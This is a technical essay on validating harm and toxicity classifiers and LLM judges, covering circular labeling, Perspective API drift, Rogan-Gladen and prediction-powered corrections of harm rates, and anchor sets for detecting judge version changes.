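Suppose annotators working alone would label all of the same 100 mildly harmful items as harmful. The classifier labels 40 of them safe, so its sensitivity is 60%. If the annotators see the classifier's labels and accept 10 of those 40, the reference contains only 90 harmful items. The classifier flagged 60 of them, so its measured sensitivity rises to 67%.

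Evaluators should hide the classifier's score from annotators and shuffle the items, because annotators can infer the verdict from an item's position in a queue sorted from most to least toxic. A team that suspects the verdict influenced its existing labels can measure the effect by showing the verdict to a random half of its annotators and comparing their labels with the other half's.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

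When a classifier and a human label disagree, the label may be wrong, so evaluators often check those items again. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did this with unusual care. Their organization, FAR.AI, tests how easily jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) obtain help with weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-5.4-mini gives each answer three scores from 0 to 1, for compliance, relevance, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. The attempt counts as a jailbreak only if these scores are at least 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 respectively.

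Five FAR.AI red-teamers, who weren't experts in the subject matter, labeled 600 answers. Their labels differed from the automated evaluator's on 84. Reviewers then relabeled these 84 answers, seeing only the request and the answer, and 18 labels changed.

| | First labels | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Wrongly flagged answers | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
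| Agreement | 86.0% | 89.0% |

The reviewers didn't know the evaluator's verdict, so they could not side with it. But every label they changed turned a disagreement into an agreement, and nobody re-examined the 516 answers on which the evaluator and the labeler already agreed. Agreement therefore could not fall, and neither error rate could rise. If the reviewers had decided each of the 84 answers they reviewed by tossing a coin, agreement would still have risen to about 93%.

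The bias is probably much smaller than that. Two annotators independently labeled a fifth of the sample with a kappa of 0.80, so with this mix of labels they disagreed on about one answer in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 5% of the first labels were wrong, or 30 out of 600. The second pass changed 18 labels. If the other 12 errors are all among the 516 agreements, correcting them would lower agreement from 89% to 87%.

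This rough estimate leaves out mistakes that the annotators and the evaluator share. Under FAR.AI's rules, a generic textbook outline doesn't count as a jailbreak. A language model and a labeler without chemistry training could both mistake such an outline for specialist guidance, and because they agreed, the outline wouldn't go to the second pass.

The 58 remaining misses are solid evidence of a weakness in the evaluator, because two separate readings found a jailbreak in each case. The second pass also removed some false evidence of weakness. Under the first labels, the evaluator had missed all five jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. The reviewers reclassified all five as unsuccessful attempts, which left no GPT-5.5 jailbreaks in the sample.

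The remedy is to mix a random sample of agreements into the blind second pass and weight any changes by the sampling rate. Adding 84 agreements would have doubled the work. If none of their labels changed, up to 3.6% of the labels on agreements, or about 18, could still be wrong. If 300 agreements were added and none changed, the limit would be about five labels.

### Items chosen by the classifier's score

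The leaderboard's validation sample is circular in a second way, because Timm and colleagues used their evaluator's verdicts to select part of it. Of the 600 answers, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they balanced these between attempts that the evaluator had classified as successful and unsuccessful. In the final labels for these two models, 188 of the 194 flagged answers (97%) and 58 of the 206 unflagged answers (28%) were jailbreaks.

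Sampling separately from flagged and unflagged attempts gives fair estimates of these two shares, but it distorts the miss rate, which depends on how many attempts the evaluator flags in normal use. The table applies the 97% and 28% to three invented mixes of flagged and unflagged attempts.

| Attempts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms among failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 0.5% |
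| 50% | 23% | 4% |
| 80% | 7% | 15% |

The published miss rate of 23.6% therefore applies to a sample in which the evaluator flags about half of the attempts on these two models. Timm and colleagues could correct the rate by weighting the answers by how often the evaluator flagged attempts in the original runs.

The other 200 answers were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of them counted as a jailbreak after the second pass, so they don't test whether the evaluator would recognize one from those models. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that if the evaluator missed some jailbreaks, there could be more than they reported. Missed jailbreaks would, if anything, strengthen the finding that Grok and Gemini are vulnerable. The finding that no jailbreak worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because the evaluator might recognize harmful answers from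 those models less often.

Selecting items by score also distorts results when evaluators rescore those items with another classifier. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 texts are toxic, and two versions of a classifier each flag 90% of the toxic texts and 1% of the rest, with independent errors. Each version flags 1,890 texts, but the second flags only about 820 of the 1,890 flagged by the first. Toxicity seems to have fallen by 57%, although the two versions are equally strict.

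This may have happened with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences often used to test whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. Its creators drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective API's score range and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the collection in February 2023. The top quarter of the range then contained 5,228 sentences and the bottom quarter 48,600. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

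Pozzobon and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in Perspective. Selection probably explains part of it, since sentences that the old version overrated were more likely to end up in the top quarter. But scores also fell for texts that nobody had selected by score. The published "expected maximum toxicity" of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, was 33.2%. This measure takes the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt and averages it over many prompts. Rescoring the same continuations months after the method's publication lowered the result to 23.6%. Perspective had therefore become more lenient on at least some kinds of text.

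Evaluators who need a classifier to find rare items can avoid most of these problems by using one unrelated to the classifier under test. They should also add a random sample of the original texts and record each item's chance of selection. For RealToxicityPrompts, rescoring a random sample of the web text the prompts came from would show how much more lenient the classifier's new version was.

### Perspective API as label source, filter and judge

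Few research fields have depended as heavily on one classifier as toxicity research has on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter language models' training data. The other 18 were critiques. Perspective was free and fast, and studies that used it could compare their results with earlier ones.

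Perspective often had several of these roles in the same line of work. Researchers used its scores to label training data for toxicity classifiers and for methods that make language models less toxic, then used Perspective to grade the results. Developers also removed text it flagged from language models' training data and later measured those models' toxicity with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. If a comment contains a threat after that point, Perspective could label it harmless. Using that label as the reference would penalize a new classifier that reads to the end and flags the threat, and reward one that ignores the ending.

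Labels from another source can expose such errors. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, human coders marked political incivility in tweets from members of Congress, and Perspective's F1 score against their labels was at most 0.33 out of 1 at any cutoff. Incivility isn't the same as toxicity, so part of the gap reflects a difference in definition. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative, and they haven't measured how much the loop distorted published results.

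Jigsaw's unannounced updates to Perspective also made scores from different dates hard to compare. HELM, a benchmark that adds new language models over time, scored each model's answers with the version of Perspective available when the model joined. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark had been running for about six months. The share of answers rated toxic changed for 13 models, and the ranking changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Rescoring made the comparison fair because every model was now scored with the same version, but it could not show whether that version's scores were correct.

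Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so researchers can still study the classifier and compare new results with old ones. They advise against using these scores as the standard for new evaluations and recommend human labels where possible. A successor that reproduced the archived scores would also reproduce Perspective's mistakes. In one published example, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

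### What evaluators can learn without an outside reference

Evaluators who have no independent labels can still measure repeatability, although a classifier can repeat the same mistake. They can learn more by editing a text to make it worse and checking whether the score rises, because they only need to know which version is worse, not how severe each one is. For example, they can change "Someone should slap that landlord" to "Someone should break that landlord's legs" and then to "Someone should kill that landlord."

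A classifier that gives these sentences 0.70, 0.93 and 0.91 fails on the last step, where the score should rise but falls, and one that gives them 0.95, 0.96 and 0.96 hardly distinguishes among them. But the test can't measure bias or linearity, because nobody knows how far the scores should rise. If one classifier's scores rise twice as much as another's on a shared scale, either the first exaggerates the differences or the second compresses them, and the test can't show which.

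Some edits should make a text more harmful without adding strong language, for instance by adding a landlord's address to a threat against them. Others should add strong language without adding harm, as in "that damn landlord". A classifier that responds mainly to crude words would accept the second kind of edit as making the text more harmful and could miss the added harm in the first.

The order also needs checking if a language model writes the edits. When Fatehkia and colleagues instructed models without safety training to violate a policy, the average compliance scores of their answers ranged from 1.95 to 3.5 on the five-point scale, depending on the model and the policy, so many answers must have violated the policy only slightly or not at all. People can check the order of each pair by saying which text is worse.

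Latent class models treat the true labels as unknown and estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several classifiers. In the simplest case, there are two classifiers and neither ever flags harmless items. Suppose each flags 60 items, and 36 items are flagged by both. The second classifier has then caught 36 of the first one's 60, or 60%. If their errors are independent, it should also have caught 60% of all the harmful items, which gives an estimated total of 60/0.60 = 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

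The estimate is correct here because the errors are independent. If both classifiers instead missed the same 40 items, they would flag the same 60, and the calculation would wrongly give 60 harmful items and a sensitivity of 100% for each classifier, as in the opening example.

False alarms add more unknowns. With two classifiers and one set of items, the analyst has to estimate the share of harmful items, two sensitivities and two specificities. The verdicts provide only three independent numbers, which are the shares of items flagged by both classifiers, by the first alone and by the second alone. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter proposed using two populations with different shares of harmful items, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. If π is the share of harmful items in one population, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity, the probability that both classifiers flag an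 item is

P(both flag) = π·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

The method assumes that each classifier has the same error rates in both populations. This is doubtful for harm, because harmful red-team prompts tend to be more severe than harmful items in public chatbot traffic, and therefore easier to detect.

Mixed severity can also break the independence assumption, even for unrelated classifiers. Suppose half the harmful items are severe and half are mild, and two classifiers each catch 95% of the severe items and 60% of the mild ones. Their errors are independent within each severity level, and each has a true sensitivity of 77.5%. But both tend to miss mild items, so they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent overall. Even with no false alarms, the model would estimate each classifier's sensitivity at 81.5%.

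With three or more raters, a single population is enough. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for this case typically starts with the majority verdict on each item and uses these verdicts to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Related classifiers can distort the results of this procedure by outvoting the others. If three judges built on the same model miss veiled threats and two unrelated judges catch them, the procedure may label the threats harmless and rate the two unrelated judges as unreliable. In the panel that Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied, it would probably estimate a high false alarm rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on financial and other advice, although that model seems to have applied a different definition of harm. FAR.AI's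 three automated scores would make a poor panel because GPT-5.4-mini produces all of them.

With three raters, the model has seven unknowns and seven observed numbers, so evaluators have no data left over to test whether the raters' errors are independent. A fourth rater leaves six spare numbers, which evaluators can use to look for dependence and add it to the model. But different patterns of dependence can fit the same verdicts about equally well and imply different error rates. To choose between them, evaluators need human labels for a random sample of the items, including some that none of the classifiers flagged.

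## Correcting reported harm rates and keeping the correction valid

When a classifier flags 12% of a model's answers, the developer usually wants to know what share of the answers is harmful. Evaluators can estimate that share from the flag rate if they have measured the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

As before, π is the true share of harmful answers, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Adding the correct flags and the false alarms gives the observed rate of flags:

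p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1), and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, but medical researchers still often skip it. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, a review of COVID-19 antibody surveys, found that fewer than 30% of papers in high-impact journals corrected for their tests' errors.

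The MLCommons panel's error rates correspond to a sensitivity of 0.836 and a specificity of 0.621. If a judge with these rates flags 45% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.45 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = 0.071 / 0.457, or 15.5%. About 71% of the flags would be false alarms.

Any observed rate below 37.9% gives a negative corrected rate, because this judge would flag 37.9% of the answers even if none were harmful. Chance can push a corrected rate slightly below zero when the true rate is low. But the panel's published rate of 18.65% would become −42%, which is another sign that its error rates don't hold for the whole benchmark. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero when it corrects GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of review comments are similar. Evaluators who do this should also publish the original negative value,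 since a large one is a useful warning.

The correction is also fragile when sensitivity is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that an LLM judge checking customer-transaction agents had a sensitivity of about 0.2. If the judge raised no false alarms, the true rate would be five times the observed rate. The paper treats this multiplier as a rough illustration because the 0.2 is a share of failure patterns, not of individual conversation turns.

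The paper also argues that a flagged rate of 0% can't limit the true rate unless independent human data establish the judge's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 0.2, zero flags among 10,000 unrelated turns would put the true rate below about 0.15%. But if the judge never recognizes some kind of harm, zero flags are compatible with any amount of it.

### Uncertainty and the denominator

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. Sampling error in the numerator is divided by J, so it grows as J shrinks. With n answers scored by the classifier, and m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless items labeled by people, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

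[ p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

Suppose the judge in the 45% example scored 10,000 answers, and people labeled 100 harmful and 100 harmless items to measure its error rates. The corrected harm rate then has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from −2% to 33%. Uncertainty about the judge's specificity contributes about 97% of the variance. Scoring another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval, but labeling more harmless items would.

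The table uses the same numbers of scores and labels, a true rate of 10%, and classifiers whose sensitivity and specificity are equal.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.2 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 6.1 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 10.4 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 22.3 points |

Evaluators who labeled 200 random answers and ignored the classifier would get a standard error of 2.1 points, slightly lower than the best row's. The correction saves labor mainly when evaluators measure the classifier's error rates once and reuse them on many later batches, but those batches may contain a different mix of harm.

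### When the severity mix changes

The classifier from the opening example catches 95% of severe items and 60% of mild ones, so its sensitivity was 0.88 on the mostly severe test set but 0.635 on live traffic. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 in both places and 10% of the traffic is harmful. It will flag 0.10 × 0.635 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.85% of the traffic. An evaluator who corrects this rate with the test set's sensitivity gets

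(0.1085 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0585 / 0.83 = 7.0%

The correction has removed the false alarms but added back too few of the misses. The uncorrected 10.85% was closer to the truth because the false alarms and misses happened to nearly cancel. If the specificity is right, the corrected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the true J and divided by the assumed J. Here that ratio is 0.585/0.83, so the evaluator would understate harm by about 30% whatever the true rate.

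Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* measured it by keeping only the 615 of 4,185 participants whose blood clearly did or clearly did not neutralize the virus, which raised the measured sensitivity of one antibody test by nearly 10 percentage points. *Serology Assays Used in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence Surveys Worldwide* therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately by disease severity.

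### Correcting by severity level

Evaluators who know the detection rate at each severity level can calculate the sensitivity for any mix. If wₖ is the share of harmful traffic at level k and Seₖ is the detection rate there,

Se = Σ wₖ·Seₖ

For the traffic above, where 10% of the harmful items are severe, this gives 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.635, and the corrected rate becomes 0.0585/0.585, or exactly 10%. The correction assumes that the evaluators know the severity mix of all harmful traffic, including items the classifier missed. If they have the mix wrong, part of the error returns. The correction also assumes that the classifier's detection rate at each severity level is the same in the test set and in the traffic.

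| Assumed share of severe items | Sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.880 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 0.775 | 8.1% |
| 30% | 0.705 | 8.9% |
| 10% (correct) | 0.635 | 10.0% |
| 0% | 0.600 | 10.6% |

A rough estimate of the severity mix can be enough to correct a reported harm rate. If people label 500 random items from the traffic and find 50 harmful ones, five of them severe, the true share of harmful items that are severe could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. The corrected harm rate would then lie between 9.3% and 10.4%, before allowing for other sources of error.

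A COVID-19 antibody survey in Juba, South Sudan, used this method with an assumed mix. The available data on test sensitivity came from patients in Boston. *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba* resampled these patients so that 80% had mild infections and 20% had severe ones, which gave an average sensitivity of 65.5%. The preprint, *Seroprevalence of anti-SARS-CoV-2 IgG antibodies in Juba, South Sudan*, used 64.7%. In the survey, 22.3% of samples tested positive, at a threshold that produced no false positives among older samples. Rogan-Gladen would raise the 22.3% to 34.5%, and the survey's own statistical model gave 38.5%. The assumed mix was based on earlier analyses and the youth of Juba's population, so nobody had checked it against infections in the city.

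Evaluators of a harm classifier can avoid assuming a severity mix by having people grade the flagged items. Out of 10,000 items in the example, the classifier flags 95 severe items, 540 mild ones and 450 harmless ones. Dividing each harmful count by its detection rate gives 95/0.95 + 540/0.60 = 1,000 harmful items, or 10%. This calculation also doesn't need the specificity, but it works poorly at severity levels the classifier seldom detects. WildGuard flagged 6.5% of the level 1 answers in BingoGuard's test set, so each flagged answer would stand for about 15, and one grading mistake would change the total by about 15.

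Specificity also needs a separate estimate for each kind of harmless content, because small errors in it greatly distort the corrected rate when harm is rare. If the specificity on the traffic were 0.97 and the evaluator assumed 0.95, the corrected rate would be 6.9% even with the right sensitivity. This 2-point error distorts the corrected rate about as much as the 24.5-point error in sensitivity did.

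### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids error rates from another test set. People label a random sample of the traffic itself, and the evaluators use it to measure how far the classifier's rate is off. If ŷ is the classifier's verdict and y the human label, both 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the estimate is

π = (average ŷ on unlabeled items) − (average of ŷ − y on labeled items)

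Suppose the classifier flags 10.85% of 9,500 unlabeled answers. On another 500 answers, sampled at random from the same traffic, it flags 56 (11.2%) and people label 52 (10.4%) as harmful. The classifier's rate is 0.8 points too high on the labeled answers, so the corrected estimate of the harm rate is 10.85 − 0.8 = 10.05%. The evaluators don't need to know the severity mix, because a random sample has the same mix as the traffic apart from chance.

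A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the classifier:

π = (average y on labeled items) + λ·(average ŷ on unlabeled items − average ŷ on labeled items)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The value of λ that minimizes the variance is

λ = n/(n + m) · π(1 − π)J / [p(1 − p)]

where n and m are the numbers of unlabeled and labeled items. It falls toward zero as the classifier becomes less informative. In the example, λ is about 0.52 and the estimate is 10.2%.

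*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variances of these methods. The table applies its formulas to the same 500 labels and 9,500 unlabeled answers, with a true rate of 10%.

| Method | Standard error, Se 0.635 and Sp 0.95 | Standard error, Se 0.95 and Sp 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.34 points | 1.34 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.04 points | 0.65 points |
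| PPI | 1.32 points | 0.61 points |
| PPI++ | 1.12 points | 0.58 points |

With the weaker classifier, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 720 human labels would, so the 9,500 classifier scores add as much precision as 220 more human labels. With the better classifier, the estimate is as precise as one from about 2,600 labels. When the classifier is weak, Rogan-Gladen gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the classifier is perfect.

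They also tried the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. People's choices served as labels for a random tenth of each dataset, or 41 to 49 comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is wide enough to cover most of the possible range from 0 to 1. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, and they seem to have added no precision, since by the usual formula the human labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

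Chen and colleagues leave the case where error rates vary by item for an extension. PPI is still correct on average in that case if the labeled sample is random, but a version that accounts for each item's likely severity could be more precise.

### When the human labels are disputed

PPI moves the classifier's rate toward the rate in the human labels. Suppose the first panel labeled 52 of 500 answers as harmful, and a second panel reads the same answers and labels 30 as harmful. The PPI estimate falls from 10.05% to 5.65%, and adding a million more classifier scores would not change the 4.4-point gap between the two estimates. Evaluators should publish an estimate for each defensible reference, as they would in a linearity study.

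Careless labeling also biases the result, because random mistakes don't cancel when harm is rare. If people mislabel 5% of all items at random and 10% are truly harmful, they will label 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% as harmful, and PPI will converge on 14% instead of 10%. A second, independent reading of the labeled sample therefore helps more than extra classifier scores.

### Testing a harm rate against a limit

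Developers sometimes need to show that a harm rate is below a limit, such as 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit α on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate:

α′ = (1 − Sp) + α·J

The model passes only if its flagged rate is clearly below α′. The required margin, for a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, is

1.645 · √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]

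If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, it will flag about 14% of answers from a model whose true harm rate is at the 10% limit. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items labeled by people, and 10,000 answers scored by the judge, the margin for sampling error is 3.3 points, so a model passes if the judge flags fewer than 10.7% of its answers. A model with a true harm rate of about 6.3% would therefore pass only about half the time. Labeling 900 harmless items instead of 100 would raise the true rate at which a model passes half the time to about 8.6%.

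Feng and colleagues also work out when this test is more powerful than human labels alone. Near the limit, and with a large number of judge scores, their condition simplifies to

J² > [ α·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − α)·Sp(1 − Sp) ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

The weaker classifier in the PPI table has a J² of 0.34, below the required 0.73, so its owner should rely on human labels. The better one has a J² of 0.88, above its required 0.15. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar comparison for estimates and identifies the true rates at which a judge with given error rates beats human labels.

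In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, tests based on PPI usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test. They prefer theirs because it shows the judge's error rates explicitly. They describe its error control as guaranteed in finite samples, but the theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. The guarantee is least secure when people have found only a few harmful items. Feng and colleagues leave disputed labels to future work and caution that a model passes only relative to the labels supplied.

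### Comparing two models

A correction can rank two models in the wrong order when they produce different kinds of harm. Suppose 10% of model A's answers are harmful, mostly mildly, and 8% of model B's are, mostly severely. The classifier's sensitivity is 0.635 on A's harmful answers and 0.88 on B's, and its specificity is 0.95 on both. It flags 10.85% of A's answers and 11.64% of B's.

| | True rate | Flagged | Corrected with Se = 0.88 | Corrected with Se = 0.635 | Corrected with each model's own Se |
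|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10.85% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Model B | 8% | 11.64% | 8.0% | 11.4% | 8% |

No shared pair of error rates can put the models in the right order. The Rogan-Gladen formula is a straight line that rises with the flagged rate whenever J is positive, so applying the same formula to both models preserves their order. It also divides the difference between them by J, which makes a wrong difference look larger. (Whether B is nevertheless the more dangerous model depends on how much worse its answers are, which neither rate shows.)

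Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers to biology exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points, and the shared correction put it behind by 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With Gemma 4 31B as judge, the corrected scores put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points.

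The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing the raw gap of 12.7 points by 0.38 gives about 33, so the correction evidently used error rates from Qwen's answers. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

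Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. A large ΔJ rules out using the same error rates for both models, but a small ΔJ doesn't show that doing so is safe. On math questions, the intervals for ΔJ included zero and the models were nearly equal, yet correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind with apparent confidence. These results come from exam answers, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful content. Developers who compare models for safety should label a random sample of each model's answers and make weaker claims if J is low.

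### How error rates go out of date

A new version of a classifier can have different error rates, as Perspective's updates showed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight LLM judges from two families on four sets of answers with known human preferences or ratings. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to the 4B model raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set and improved results on another. No other step between neighboring models, including those from MiniMax M2 to M2.7, produced a significant gain after correction for multiple tests.

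An old correction can stop being valid even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. If a new version's sensitivity falls by 5 points and its specificity rises by 5 points, its accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't change, but the Rogan-Gladen correction does. Yang and colleagues also found that newer judges kept some old faults. MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing were swapped. The paper recommends recording how often a program failed to read the judge's output and how it handled those failures. For a harm classifier, counting unreadable outputs as "safe" would lower the sensitivity even if the model hadn't changed.

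A new policy changes the error rates even if the classifier stays the same. If a site starts to prohibit veiled threats, a classifier that never flagged them loses sensitivity. The evaluators have to relabel their items under the new policy before they measure the error rates again.

New content can also invalidate a correction, and the right remedy depends on what changed. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, distinguish two assumptions that let researchers apply a calibration to new data. The first is that the distribution of scores stays the same among harmful items and among harmless ones. Rogan-Gladen relies on this assumption, which holds if harmful items become more common but stay the same in kind, and fails if they shift from severe to mild. The second is that items with a given score keep the same probability of being harmful. A change in how common harm is can break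 this assumption, as in the earlier example where an 80% probability fell to 4%. Wu and Resnick applied the framework to toxic comments about news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, with Perspective as the classifier. Evaluators who can't defend either assumption need new human labels.

### What an anchor set can detect

Evaluators can detect changes in the classifier by rescoring an anchor set. Because the texts and their reference values stay fixed, a change in the scores must come from the classifier, its prompt or its settings. Evaluators can't use the same fixed texts to detect that users have started posting new kinds of threats.

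*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used 48 anchors to compare versions of LLM judges that rated machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of a larger set of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. The paper proposes a different response to each kind of change.

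| Change on the anchors | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer separate the items | Over half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use the new version |
| The order of the items has changed | The two versions agree on the order less than either agrees with itself on a rerun | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
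| Scores have moved up or down together | Over 10% of anchors cross the cutoff | Recalibrate |

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data, then tried them on two more pairs of models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the anchors crossed the cutoff, so the rule required recalibration. But on the larger set 33% of the proposals crossed it, and recalibrating with the anchors reduced this only to 19%. For Gemma, the anchors instead overstated the change. Anchors are therefore better for detecting that error rates have changed than for estimating the new rates.

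The test also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) finds that judges change some verdicts even when their version is fixed, and that the share of items affected differs about 40-fold between judges. This share grows with the number of reruns, so evaluators need to measure it for their own classifier and state how many reruns they used.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If nothing changes and an evaluator runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one alarm in the year is 93%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows the same problem in continuous monitoring, where a standard test repeated after every anchor score raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

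Li's alternative keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each anchor score, the program multiplies the total by a factor that is above 1 if the score has moved in the suspected direction and below 1 if it has moved the other way. If the classifier hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Evaluators can therefore check the total as often as they like.

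Whether the method detects a change of judge depends on the size of the anchor set and how often anchors are scored. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 ordinary items, the method detected the switch in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items, it detected the switch in 100% of runs on chatbot answers and 83% on summaries. Zhang and Yang consider about 24 anchors the minimum, but they rescored the whole set at a known version change, and most of their shifts were larger.

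Li tracks the average gap between the judge and the human labels, so a change that raises scores for mild items and lowers them for severe ones could go unnoticed. Evaluators should keep separate totals for upward and downward changes at each severity level. With five levels, that makes ten totals, and an alarm threshold of 200 for each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

### A routine for harm classifiers

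A reasonable starting size is 200 anchors, with 40 unrelated texts at each of five severity levels. If evaluators test a yes/no gate at each severity level with a 1% significance threshold, they need at least eight changed verdicts to detect a shift, even if all change in the same direction. With 40 anchors, the smallest detectable change is therefore 20 percentage points. With 200 anchors at one level, it is 4 points. Developers who worry most about missed attack plans should put more anchors at the extreme level. The anchors should stay out of training data, and at least two people should have labeled each one independently.

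On the day of the full accuracy study, the evaluators score every anchor five times to measure the variation between runs. They score the anchors again before adopting any new version, prompt or cutoff. If the classifier is hosted and can change without notice, they also score the anchors weekly and update the running totals. Each quarter, people label about 500 random items from the traffic without seeing the classifier's verdicts. These labels provide a PPI++ estimate, a rough severity mix and a check on the old correction. For example, if the old correction gives a harm rate of 7.0% but people label 52 of the 500 items as harmful, the correction has failed, because the plausible range from the labels is about 8% to 13%.

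Four events should trigger a new study across the severity range:

- an alarm at any severity level that a rerun of the anchors confirms
- a policy change that alters the reference value of any anchor
- a corrected rate outside the range that the quarterly labels support
- a new type of harmful content that the anchors don't cover

Until the study is finished, the developer can publish the PPI++ estimate from the latest labels in place of the old correction. If the old version is still available, the developer can run both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks to measure how much of any jump in the harm rate comes from the switch. After the study, the evaluators should add anchors for the new content and keep most of the old ones, so that later scores stay comparable with earlier ones.
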